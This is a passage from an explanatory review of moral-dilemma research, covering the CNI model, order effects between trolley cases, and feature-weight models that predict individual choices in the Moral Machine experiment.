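3. If the answer follows neither, the person does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*.

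These steps describe patterns in people's answers, not a sequence of thoughts. The chance of acting in each version is the sum of the probabilities of the routes that lead to action. The table shows two invented people. Lena is sensitive to both consequences and norms (*C* = 0.5, *N* = 0.8), while Omar is hardly sensitive to consequences and not at all to norms (*C* = 0.1, *N* = 0). Neither has a general preference for action or inaction (*I* = 0.5).

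| Version | Chance of acting | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give fatal medication to stop a deadly virus | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 55% | 55% |
| Give fatal medication to stop stomach cramps | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 5% | 45% |
| Send the student home and risk spreading stomach cramps | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 95% | 55% |
| Send the student home and risk spreading a deadly virus | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 45% | 45% |

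The first version has the structure of a trolley problem, and Lena and Omar are equally likely to act in it. A researcher who used only such cases would call them equally utilitarian. But Omar would kill the student to spare people stomach cramps 45% of the time, and Lena only 5%.

Researchers can calculate the three numbers from such percentages. The gap between the first two rows is *C*, which for Lena is 55% − 5%, or 0.5. The gap between the last row and the second is (1 − *C*)*N*. For Lena this is 0.4, so *N* is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The second row then gives *I*. Answers from real people never fit the four formulas exactly, so researchers choose the values of *C*, *N* and *I* that fit best. They also need many answers from each person, so they usually give each one 24 or 48 dilemmas.

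Gawronski and Ng tested how well these numbers predict answers to other dilemmas by reanalysing data from 702 Polish participants who had answered both the CNI dilemmas and the two trolley cases. As expected, people more sensitive to consequences (*C*) were more willing to sacrifice the one person, and people more sensitive to norms (*N*) were less willing. Sensitivity to consequences mattered more in the switch case than in the footbridge case, and the reverse was true for sensitivity to norms. A general preference for inaction (*I*) was related only to refusing to push, although this may be because *I* is harder to measure. Scores taken a month apart correlated at 0.41 for *I*, compared with 0.81 for *C* and 0.84 for *N*.

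The switch and footbridge cases do not measure a single disposition equally well. Two people who both flip the switch because it saves more lives may disagree about the footbridge case if only one is strongly committed to the norm against killing.

Some researchers reject *I* as a separate factor. They argue that a reluctance to act is part of deontological morality, which strictly forbids harming people but merely praises those who help. If so, someone who neither pushes the man nor grabs his arm could be following a principle consistently, and the model would be wrong to treat this as a departure from moral norms. Whichever view is right, a researcher needs to know about the pattern to predict the person's next answer, because the disagreement is about what to call it.

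### Sensitivity to moral principles

Another way to find out why people judge cases as they do is to change one feature at a time. Bostyn, Roets and Conway (2021), in *Sensitivity to Moral Principles Predicts Both Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies*, did this in five studies with 1,218 people, of whom 22 failed an attention check. They tested three principles that philosophers and psychologists have discussed:

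- The action principle: causing harm is worse than allowing it.
- The intention principle: harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect.
- The contact principle: harming someone through physical contact is worse than harming them without it.

Each participant judged eight trolley cases, one for every combination of the three features. In a case with contact but no action, for example, the bystander has already taken the hand of a workman stuck on the track and must decide whether to leave him there so that his body stops the trolley. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity to the action principle as the difference between their average rating for the four cases in which the harm required an action and their average rating for the four in which it did not. They calculated sensitivity to the other two principles in the same way.

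On average, participants followed all three. Across the studies combined, the differences were 0.43 standard deviations for action, 0.34 for intention and 0.51 for contact. But individuals varied widely. In the largest study, participants rated harm through action only 0.18 points worse than harm through inaction on a five-point scale, while the standard deviation of people's scores was 0.54. Many participants must have made little distinction between the two, or even judged inaction worse.

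Sensitivity to a principle in these eight cases hardly predicted ordinary scores in a separate set of dilemmas. Sensitivity to the action principle correlated at −0.07 with accepting sacrifices, and sensitivity to the other two principles showed no relation. With process dissociation, however, people more sensitive to any of the three principles had higher *D* scores (correlations above 0.12) and higher *U* scores (correlations above 0.15). These two tendencies favor opposite choices when causing harm would save lives, so they largely cancelled out in the ordinary scores.

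Bostyn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some people engage more deeply with moral dilemmas and try to balance the victim's interests against the group's. Careless answering could also produce part of this pattern. Someone who answers at random rejects about half of the harms in every kind of case, which gives a *U* score near 0, a *D* score near 0.5 and no consistent sensitivity to any principle. Attentive participants would tend to score higher on all three, whether or not they cared more about morality. The fifth study excluded people who failed an attention check and still found the pattern, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it.

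The correlations are small, perhaps partly because a difference between two averages of four ratings is an imprecise measure. The results still count against the idea that people who draw principled distinctions between cases are simply less concerned about outcomes.

The studies also asked participants whether they agreed with the three principles. Agreement correlated at only 0.11 with sensitivity to the action and contact principles, and at 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, for the intention principle. People's stated principles are therefore a poor basis for predicting their judgments. Someone who says that using a person as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect is hardly more likely than others to judge the trolley cases that way. They may have failed to notice the feature in the cases, or decided that five lives outweighed it, and the low correlation does not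 show which.

### From judgments to choices

Predictions also become less reliable when the question changes from "Is it acceptable?" to "Would you do it?" Jiang and Harvey list three earlier studies in which people's hypothetical choices were more utilitarian than their judgments. In one, 85% said they would act in the trolley cases, but only 65% considered acting permissible. In another, about 53% said they would act, though 66% thought acting would be wrong.

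Jiang and Harvey found the opposite when they asked participants how many people out of 100 would consider the act acceptable. Both English and Chinese participants gave higher figures for other people's approval than for their own likelihood of acting, and the gap was larger among the Chinese participants. People's estimates of what others will accept evidently differ from what they accept themselves, so a survey cannot use those estimates to measure participants' own views.

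Gawronski and Ng combined the available CNI studies that compared judgments with hypothetical choices. People were less sensitive to norms and had a stronger preference for inaction when choosing what to do than when judging what was right, but their sensitivity to consequences was about the same. In a trolley problem, lower sensitivity to norms makes people more likely to push, while a stronger preference for inaction makes them less likely to. These effects can cancel out, which may be why studies that used only trolley problems found inconsistent differences between judgments and choices.

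In the mouse experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, people's hypothetical answers did not predict their real choices. However, 84% of participants pressed the button, which left few refusals to predict. Each person also made only one real decision, which chance circumstances could have affected. These limits make a weak relation hard to detect, but they would not have hidden a very strong one.

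The later experiment, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, found a moderate relation, perhaps partly because its victims were human. Someone who would refuse to push a man off a bridge may have no similar objection to harming a mouse.

A handbook chapter, *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, calls the evidence that hypothetical judgments predict actual behaviour "rather mixed and inconclusive". Some of the studies it cites measured behaviour in economic games, where nobody has to harm anyone. Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, found that people with stronger utilitarian tendencies in dilemmas gave more in a public goods game, and confirmed this in a preregistered second study. This need not conflict with the near independence of instrumental harm and impartial beneficence, because Simpson used process dissociation, which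 separates concern for outcomes from indifference to harm, and included dilemmas in which the participants themselves would be harmed. Players in a public goods game also give up something for the group, but they don't harm anyone to do so, so the result doesn't show whether the generous players would also push the man off the bridge.

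## Does judging one case change the judgment of the next?

Researchers who study whether moral judgments are correlated usually ask each person about several dilemmas, often one after another. Some of the similarity between a person's answers may therefore arise because judging one dilemma affects the judgment of the next. Experiments that vary the order of trolley problems show that order clearly affects people's judgments, mostly in one direction.

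### Footbridge first

In an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of people accepted flipping the switch when they judged that case first, but only 78% did after judging the footbridge case. The order made almost no difference to the push, which 46% accepted in one order and 48% in the other. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from 1996. In one of those experiments, people rated the switch case on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it followed two cases about killing a healthy person to save five who were dying.

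A wish to be consistent can't explain this on its own. It would also lead people who had just approved of sacrificing one person at the switch to approve of the push, but judging the switch case first does not make people noticeably more willing to push.

Wiegmann and colleagues also gave people five trolley cases in a row, with three intermediate cases, including the trapdoor version, between the footbridge and the switch. According to *Order Effects in Moral Judgment* (Wiegmann and Okan, 2012), people who rejected the action in one case nearly always rejected it in the next, but approval did not carry over to cases that people reject when they judge them alone. Rejecting the action in the footbridge case could therefore lead people to reject it in each intermediate case and then in the switch case.

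### The causal model theory

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, proposed that the effect depends on how the act in each case causes its good and bad outcomes. Flipping the switch leads to the rescue by one causal path and to the death on the side track by another. If the trolley broke down just after changing tracks, the rescue would still succeed and nobody would die. On the footbridge, a single path leads from the push, through the man's death, to the rescue.

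The theory explains carryover in four steps:

1. Each case has a default evaluation, which is how people judge it when they see it alone or first. Most people approve at the switch, which suggests that the path to the rescue stands out. Most disapprove on the footbridge, which suggests that the path to the death stands out.
2. A path can stand out by itself only if it does not run through the other outcome. At the switch, people can focus on either the rescue or the death. On the footbridge they can focus on the push and the death, but they cannot trace the path to the rescue without passing through the death.
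3. People map the path that stood out in the first case onto the second. If the second case has a matching path that can stand out by itself, they now focus on that path.
4. Their judgment of the second case then moves towards their judgment of the first, provided that the default evaluations differ enough to leave room for a change.

People who judge the footbridge case first can map its path from the act to the death onto the switch case, so flipping the switch looks more like killing. When people judge the switch case first, their judgment of the push stays the same, because the footbridge case has no separate path to the rescue for them to focus on.

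### Testing the theory

Wiegmann and Waldmann tested these predictions in online experiments with British participants, who rated from 1 (certainly no) to 6 (certainly yes) whether someone should carry out the act. Each act killed one person and saved three, or 1,000 in the last two rows of the table.

| Case | Paired with | Rating when judged first | Rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|---|
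| Switch | Footbridge | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Footbridge | Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | Push to safety | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| Push to safety | Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Footbridge | Push to safety | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Push to safety | Footbridge | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Other cases with separate paths | Other cases with a single path | 3.87 | 3.33 |
| Other cases with a single path | Other cases with separate paths | 2.60 | 2.69 |
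| Switch, 1,000 saved | Footbridge, 1,000 saved | 4.94 | 3.66 |
| Footbridge, 1,000 saved | Switch, 1,000 saved | 3.08 | 3.37 |

The "push to safety" case reverses the causal order of the footbridge case. Three people are standing on the track, and their bodies would stop the trolley before it reached someone further along. A bystander can push the three out of the way, but the trolley will then kill the other person. Here the rescue leads to the death, so people judging the case cannot focus on the death without also considering the rescue.

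The theory therefore predicts no carryover between the footbridge and the push to safety, although both involve pushing people and their ratings are more than two points apart. The experiment found none, whichever case came first. With 138 participants, it could have missed a small effect, but a drop of more than about 0.4 points in the rating of the push to safety would be hard to reconcile with the data. By comparison, the rating of the switch case dropped by 0.89 points after the footbridge. The evidence for the predicted rise in approval of the switch after the push to safety is weaker, because the rise was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks only for changes in the predicted direction.

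The "other cases" were stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous gas. In the single-path version of the fire story, a bystander uses an injured man as a battering ram to clear an exit for three trapped people. In the separate-path version, the bystander presses a button that removes the oxygen from the hallway, which puts out the fire but suffocates the injured man. Wiegmann and Waldmann paired cases within and between stories. Their figures for the individual pairings imply that ratings of the separate-path cases dropped by 0.55 points after a single-path case from the same story and by 0.54 after one from a different story. Carryover therefore did not depend on shared surface features.

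In a final experiment, participants rated each act from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving lives). The switch averaged 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 when it came after the footbridge case, while the push averaged about 2.5 in either order. This fits the idea that the footbridge case changes how people describe the switch. But people may also have rated the switch closer to killing because they had come to disapprove of it.

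### Emotion, principles and the wish to be consistent

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory attributes many refusals to push in the footbridge case to a strong negative emotion. If this emotion lingers, it might also lower approval of the switch. Wiegmann and Okan tested this with two other disturbing stories, one about sibling incest and one about parents who neglected their baby while playing an online game. Neither story affected ratings of the switch, although the footbridge case lowered them from 4.02 to 3.28 in the same experiment.

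They also changed the footbridge case so that the push would save nobody. Killing a man for nothing should upset people at least as much as killing him to save others, but judging this version first did not significantly lower approval of the switch. The causal model theory also has trouble explaining this result, because people could still map the path from the push to the death. Wiegmann and Waldmann restrict their theory to dilemmas, and a push that saves nobody hardly counts as one. Even so, the result suggests that people need to see a trade-off in both cases before they connect them.

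People may also think of the principle "do not kill" when they judge the footbridge case, and then apply it to the switch. Wiegmann and Okan tested whether a principle could carry over in the opposite direction, using the principle of saving the greater number. In one experiment, students justified their judgment of the switch before judging the other cases. In another, students first judged a case in which a bystander could save either three people or one, and the choice itself harmed no one. Neither change affected later judgments. But the principle of saving the greater number might be too weak to override people's reaction to the push, so these experiments leave open whether "do not kill" carries over.

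Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman suggested in 2012 that people want to treat acts with the same outcome alike, and that their judgment of the push changes their judgment of the switch because it is stronger. The experiment with 1,000 lives at stake was meant to test a similar idea. The larger number moved the average rating of the push close to the middle of the scale and made approval of the switch more extreme, so judging the switch first should now have changed the rating of the push. Instead, the switch rating dropped by 1.28 points when it came after the push, while the push rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.29 points when it came after the switch. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an average near the middle can hide strong opinions on both sides.

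### Teacups instead of people

If emotion causes carryover, the effect should disappear when nobody gets hurt. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) tested this with dilemmas about teacups. In one, a toy train is about to break five cups, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will break one. In the other, a toy truck is about to break the cups, and someone can stop it only by throwing a cup at it.

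When the researchers asked 311 people whether the person should act, the order of the cases changed both judgments. People judged diverting the train 0.45 standard deviations less acceptable after the throwing case, and throwing the cup 0.27 standard deviations more acceptable after the train case. An emotional reaction to a victim can't explain these shifts, which supports the causal model theory against its main rival. But the theory predicts that the judgment of the throw won't change, because the causal path from the throw to saving the five cups includes the broken one.

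A separate group of 333 people judged whether each act broke a household rule against breaking teacups. They thought throwing a cup broke the rule more clearly than diverting the train did, but the order in which they judged the cases had no significant effect. The theory predicts that the throwing case should have changed judgments of the train case here too. When Mihailov and colleagues asked about people and a rule against killing, the usual one-way pattern appeared, although the change in judgments of the switch case fell just short of statistical significance.

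Mihailov and colleagues suggest that when the things sacrificed have no moral status, causal paths matter less and people look mainly at the outcomes. They proposed this after seeing the results, and they describe the two-way effect as a puzzle that needs replication. A simpler explanation of that effect is that people want their judgments to be consistent. If few people feel strongly about teacups, either judgment can shift to match the other. This explanation does not account for why the effect vanished when the question was about a household rule.

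### Do philosophers avoid these effects?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes the expertise defence, the argument that findings about laypeople do not extend to trained philosophers. On one version of this argument, the order of the trolley cases should matter less to professional philosophers because most of them already know the cases.

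Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), tested whether expertise and reflection reduce order effects. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 other academics. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case and were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case. The philosophers showed order effects at least as large as those of the other academics, and reflection did not reduce them. The effects were also no smaller among participants who reported familiarity with the trolley problem or expertise on the issues. Participants who said they had held a stable opinion before the study were no less affected, so people can believe their opinion is settled and still answer differently when the order of the cases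 changes.

The order of the cases also influenced which principles philosophers endorsed. In the 2012 study, those who judged the footbridge case before the switch case were more likely to judge the two alike, and then to reject the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm used as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. Order also affected philosophers' views on moral luck, or whether someone is more to blame when the same careless act happens to cause harm, but not their views on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern for all three principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman consider this part of the evidence tentative.

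### Can one case change a principle?

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested whether judging one dilemma makes people revise a general principle. Most people agree that in life-or-death situations one should always take "whatever means necessary to save the most lives", but most also reject killing the patient for his organs in the transplant case. In the experiments, one group judged the transplant case among several unrelated stories, while a comparison group read other stories. Participants then rated their agreement with the principle on an unnumbered slider, which made it hard to remember and repeat an earlier answer.

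The table gives the chance that a random person from the comparison group agreed with the principle more than a random person from the transplant group. A figure of 50% would mean no effect. The figures for the first experiment are based on the assumption that scores followed a bell curve.

| | Asked immediately | Asked again about six hours later | Asked only about six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
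| First experiment | 71% | 66% | not tested |
| Second experiment | 82% | 80% | 67% |

The change lasted for hours and appeared even in people who had not rated the principle straight after the transplant case, so a passing emotion or a wish to look consistent to the researchers is unlikely to explain it. Only about a third of participants came back for the second part, 67 in the first experiment and 120 in the second. Their immediate ratings did not differ significantly from those of participants who dropped out.

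It is less clear what changed. Horne and colleagues think that people notice that their judgment conflicts with the principle, and then agree with the principle less to make their beliefs coherent. But the transplant case may also have reminded people that "whatever means necessary" includes killing an innocent patient. They would then have rated the principle lower because they understood it differently, not because their values had changed. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have read the principle in a weaker sense, but think it plausible that most had such acts in mind.

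This kind of revision could explain some carryover between cases. Refusing to push may weaken a person's belief in saving the most lives and so lower their approval of the switch. Revision would also explain why a push that saves nobody has no such effect, since refusing it does not conflict with that belief. But judging the footbridge case first should then also have lowered approval of the push to safety, which, like the switch, kills one person to save three, and it did not.

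### Reasoning by comparing cases

People can also make their judgments more coherent without relying on a principle. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning, and *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) builds a method for ethics on their account. The reasoning begins when someone notices that they have given opposite verdicts on two cases that seem alike in every morally relevant way. They can then look for a difference that justifies both verdicts, or change one of the verdicts.

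Suppose someone thinks it is wrong to raise dogs for slaughter but doesn't object to raising pigs for slaughter. A friend points out that pigs are also intelligent and also suffer. The person might reply that dogs have a special relationship with humans, but must then decide whether that justifies the difference. If it doesn't, they might stop eating pork, or they might conclude that eating dogs is acceptable after all. The comparison reveals a conflict but doesn't determine which judgment should change.

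In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May argue that comparing cases can change attitudes for the better on issues such as charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes Campbell and Kumar's account as a relatively optimistic response to evidence that moral judgment is confused. In their account, comparing cases helps people deal with conflicts between quick, emotional reactions and slower deliberation. Whether people feel pressure to judge like cases alike is a separate question from whether they should.

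Consistency reasoning may account for part of the order effect. Someone who refuses to push, then sees no important difference at the switch, has a reason to refuse there too. It may also explain why judgments don't carry over between the footbridge and the push to safety, since pushing people out of danger is obviously different from pushing someone into it. But if people compared the cases fully, they should reach the same pair of verdicts in either order. Someone who approved of using the switch and then refused to push would withdraw the approval or find a difference that justified both answers. Researchers could test whether people do this by letting participants revise their first answer after seeing the second case.

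The results for philosophers make deliberate comparison a less likely explanation. Many of them must have compared the switch and footbridge cases long before the experiment, yet the order in which they saw the cases still affected their answers.

### What this means for surveys

Carryover can make two unrelated opinions look related. In an invented example, 100 people have opinions about the push that are unrelated to their opinions about the switch. When they judge the cases separately, 50 accept the push and 80 accept the switch. When they judge the footbridge first, 16 of those who refuse to push also reject the switch, which they would otherwise have accepted. Acceptance of the switch therefore falls by 16 percentage points, as much as Lanteri and colleagues found.

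| | Judged separately | Footbridge judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 40 | 40 |
| Accept the push only | 10 | 10 |
| Accept the switch only | 40 | 24 |
| Refuse both | 10 | 26 |
| Correlation between the answers | 0 | 0.33 |

The correlation in the last column comes entirely from asking the questions together, but a researcher who saw only that column might conclude that people have a modest general tendency to accept or reject sacrificing one person for several. In real data, correlations between dilemmas probably reflect both carryover and lasting differences between people, because carryover can't readily explain why answers also correlate with personality traits measured by a separate questionnaire.

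The order also affects how much a feature seems to matter. In Wiegmann and Waldmann's first experiment, people who judged the switch first rated it 1.95 points higher than the push. Those who judged the push first rated the switch only 1.11 points higher. When each case's rating came from people who judged it first, the gap was 2.00 points, so judging the push first reduced the gap by almost half.

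Presenting the cases in random order keeps any one order from biasing the whole survey, but many participants will still carry a judgment from one case to the next. Their answers will also differ partly because they saw the cases in different orders. Separating the cases in time should help, although Wiegmann and Waldmann left the effect of a delay to future research, and the revised principle in Horne and colleagues' experiments lasted for at least six hours. Researchers could reduce carryover by comparing a person's judgment of the first dilemma in one session with their judgment of a different dilemma that comes first in a session weeks later.

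## Can weights on abstract features, learned from some dilemmas, predict a person's other choices?

Feature-weight models are mainly meant to predict choices in dilemmas that nobody has judged yet, which a correlation between answers to two other dilemmas cannot do. They describe each option by its abstract features and use a person's past choices to estimate how much each feature counts for that person. They then use these weights to predict what the person will choose when the same features appear in new combinations. The studies of kidney patients used such models to measure how stable people's priorities were.

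### From features to a probability

Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can spare only one of two groups of pedestrians. We first count the features of each group, such as how many people and how many children it contains. We then multiply each count by a feature weight, a number for how much that feature matters to the person choosing. The score of option A, with features *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, is

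*U*(A) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

This is an additive model, because each feature adds a fixed amount to the score whatever else is present. The logistic function turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the person chooses A over B:

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*U*(A) − *U*(B)))

If two options have equal scores, the predicted chance of choosing either is 50%. The higher-scoring option has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. Under this model, people are least predictable when the scores are close. Doubling all of someone's weights doesn't change which option scores higher, but it makes the choice more predictable, so the weights reflect both what people care about and how consistently they answer.

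In this invented example, Ines gives more weight to children, while David cares more about numbers and about who is obeying the traffic lights.

| | Ines | David |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per person saved | 0.5 | 1 |
| Extra weight per child | 2 | 1 |
| Extra weight per person crossing on red | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| **First dilemma:** two adults and a child, or one adult (no lights) | 3.5 against 0.5 | 4 against 1 |
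| Chance of saving the larger group | 95% | 95% |
| **Second dilemma:** a child crossing on red, or two adults crossing on green | 2 against 1 | 0.5 against 2 |
| Chance of saving the child | 73% | 18% |

The two agree on the first dilemma, and the model gives them exactly the same probability there, but it predicts that they will probably choose differently in the second. We could not have learned this from their first answers, because saving the larger group fits any weights for which the child's extra weight plus twice the weight per person is positive. To estimate someone's weights, we need their choices in dilemmas that trade off the features in different ways.

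### Learning from eight choices

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposed that people learn abstract moral principles from those around them, such as how much more to value relatives than strangers. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) turned this theory into a method for predicting individual choices and tested it on data from the Moral Machine.

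The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each session has 13 dilemmas with two possible outcomes each, and the potential victims are drawn from 20 characters, including children, doctors, criminals and dogs. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists nine preferences that the dilemmas measure. Six concern the potential victims' age, number, gender, fitness, social status and species. The other three are for sparing pedestrians over passengers, sparing people who cross lawfully, and letting the car stay on course.

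Kim and colleagues converted the characters and their circumstances into 18 abstract features. An old man and an old woman share the feature "old", so a choice about one also provides information about how the person values the other. But eight choices between two options can produce only 256 different patterns of answers, far too few to determine 18 weights with any precision. The model therefore also learns from other people. It treats each person's weights as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution for the group:

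*w*ᵢ ~ Normal(*w*ᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the set of person *i*'s weights, and *w*ᵍ is the set of average weights for the group. Σᵍ describes how much people differ on each weight and how the weights vary together. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because it estimates the individual and group weights at the same time.

A simplified case with one weight shows the effect. Suppose the group's average weight for children is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people. One person's eight choices, taken alone, suggest a weight of 3, with a standard error of 1. The model averages the two figures, dividing each by its squared uncertainty:

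(1/0.5² + 3/1²) / (1/0.5² + 1/1²) = 7/5 = 1.4

The estimate stays close to the group's average because eight choices are weak evidence. If 128 choices still gave a weight of 3, the standard error would be about 0.25 and the estimate would rise to 2.6. Predictions from a few answers therefore depend heavily on what other people chose.

Correlations between the weights let the model predict a little more. If people who give unusual weight to babies also give unusual weight to pregnant women, a choice about a baby changes the prediction for a dilemma about a pregnant woman. The stronger the correlation, the larger the change. On Kahane and colleagues' scale, for example, instrumental harm and impartial beneficence correlate at only 0.14, so the prediction for someone two standard deviations above average on the first is 0.28 standard deviations above average on the second.

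### What the comparisons isolate

Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 people who had completed a session. They fitted their model to the first eight choices made by between 4 and 128 of these people, then used it to predict each person's remaining five. They compared its predictions with those of three simpler models.

| Model | What has a weight | Separate weights for each person | Learns from other people |
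|---|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | Each character | No | Yes |
| Shared feature weights | Each abstract feature | No | Yes |
| Isolated personal weights | Each abstract feature | Yes | No |
| Full model | Each abstract feature | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the two shared-weight models shows the benefit of abstraction. Comparing the full model with shared feature weights shows the benefit of treating people as individuals, and comparing it with isolated personal weights shows the benefit of information about the group. Kim and colleagues report a gain from each. Adding more people improved every model except the one with isolated personal weights, which could not use the extra data.

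The benefit of individual weights is the most important evidence here on whether preferences carry over. It means that a person's first eight choices helped predict their next five, beyond what the group's choices could predict. Some of this benefit could come from earlier choices influencing later ones, since all 13 came from one session.

In a further analysis of 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, people took longer to judge dilemmas for which the model's prediction was close to 50%. The model had not used response times, so this is independent evidence that it can identify close decisions. This is weaker evidence about individuals, because some dilemmas are hard for almost everyone.

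All of these tests involved the same self-driving car. The last five dilemmas combined the characters and traffic lights in new ways but introduced no new kind of moral problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether principles learned in one domain can predict decisions in others.

### How much can a model of the average person predict?

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used far more Moral Machine data but did not try to distinguish between individuals. The researchers fitted each model to 80% of about 15 million choices between two groups of pedestrians and tested it on the rest.

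| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two rules: a penalty for swerving and one for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| The values of the characters, added up | 71.9% |
| Both of these | 75.6% |
| Both, plus contrasts between the groups and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last figure is the most that a model could achieve without information about who was answering. It is slightly too high, because Agrawal and colleagues calculated it from the same answers that it predicts. About a fifth of the answers went against the majority, and a model would need information about the individual to predict those. Even such a model could not exceed the repeatability limit.

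When people mostly agree, a model that treats everyone alike can predict three out of four choices correctly, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has learned anyone's personal values. To show that individual preferences carry over, researchers need to find that a model with personal weights predicts choices better than one with shared weights, as in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

### Where addition fails

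A model that added up feature weights predicted people's choices almost as well as the neural network, which could combine features in any way the data supported. The gap was about one percentage point. But the additive model's mistakes were concentrated in particular dilemmas, where it could be badly wrong.

To find these dilemmas, Agrawal and colleagues compared the additive model's predictions with the neural network's rather than with the raw data, because many of the largest gaps between the additive model and the data looked like flukes. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26% chose to kill the humans.

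The comparison showed that the additive model made a systematic error when a person crossing illegally stood in the car's path and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The model added the penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for swerving, and the total outweighed the extra value of a human life. In the dilemma with the largest error, it predicted that 70% of people would let the car kill the human, but only 30% did. Most people seemed to follow a rule that humans come before animals, regardless of the traffic lights. A separate experiment with choices between a human and a dog confirmed that people applied this rule less to criminals.

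These are errors about averages, which can depart from addition even if every individual adds. If some people care only about species and others mostly about traffic rules, one set of weights may not reproduce the group's answers. A second finding is harder to explain in this way. Suppose that people choose between a girl and an old woman, and then between the same two when each is accompanied by another woman. In an additive model, the two extra women cancel out:

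[*U*(girl) + *U*(woman)] − [*U*(old woman) + *U*(woman)] = *U*(girl) − *U*(old woman)

People did treat the two dilemmas alike when the girl's side was crossing legally. But when it was crossing illegally, they were less willing to save the girl if a woman was with her. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who cross on red but expect an adult to know better. A preregistered experiment found three of the four differences that this pattern predicts.

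Penalizing each person who crosses on red, as Kim and colleagues' model does, would not solve the problem. It would explain why the extra woman harms the girl's chances when their side is crossing illegally. But it would also predict that she improves the girl's chances when the other side is crossing illegally, because the old woman's companion would add a second penalty there, and people's choices did not show that effect. A model can represent the pattern with an interaction term, an extra weight that applies only when certain features occur together, in this case "adult present" and "crossing illegally".

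Interaction terms make individuals harder to predict because they add many more weights to estimate. Eighteen features form 153 pairs, and few people will answer enough dilemmas to provide evidence about each pair. Researchers can estimate the interactions from millions of answers and assume they are the same for everyone, but then the model doesn't learn how features combine for each individual.

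Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated people to examine what happens when a model's form doesn't match how a person decides. Someone choosing between kidney patients might favour those under 50 but otherwise not care about age. An additive model with one weight for age could correctly predict that this person prefers a patient of 30 to one of 70, but it would also predict a preference for a patient of 20 over one of 45, which the person doesn't have. Other simulated people used interactions between features, such as giving dependents more weight when the patient was young, or relied on a feature missing from the model. The model became less accurate as the number of interactions or missing features grew.

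Changing weights caused a different problem for active learning, which chooses each new question based on earlier answers so that it can learn a person's weights from fewer questions. When simulated people who weighed ten features changed their weights after 20 or 30 choices, active learning did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because the early answers had become misleading. One of the active methods worked well despite random errors in close decisions, but had little advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next. These simulations show what could go wrong, but not how often real people use if-then rules or interactions. The kidney studies suggest that real people's weights do change.

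### Finding the features with a language model

In the Moral Machine, researchers chose in advance which features would vary, but everyday dilemmas have no preset list of features. Someone deciding whether to tell a friend an uncomfortable truth may be thinking about honesty, loyalty or privacy, and a researcher who leaves one of these out cannot infer its influence from the weights on the others.

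Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used a language model to find the features. The model generated reasons for choosing each action in pairs from a collection of everyday dilemmas, and condensed these reasons into ten features, including moral integrity, social harmony, respect for tradition, efficiency and privacy. It then compared pairs of actions on each feature to produce scores. The researchers used these scores to find a direction for each feature in an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that they could score any new action from its wording.

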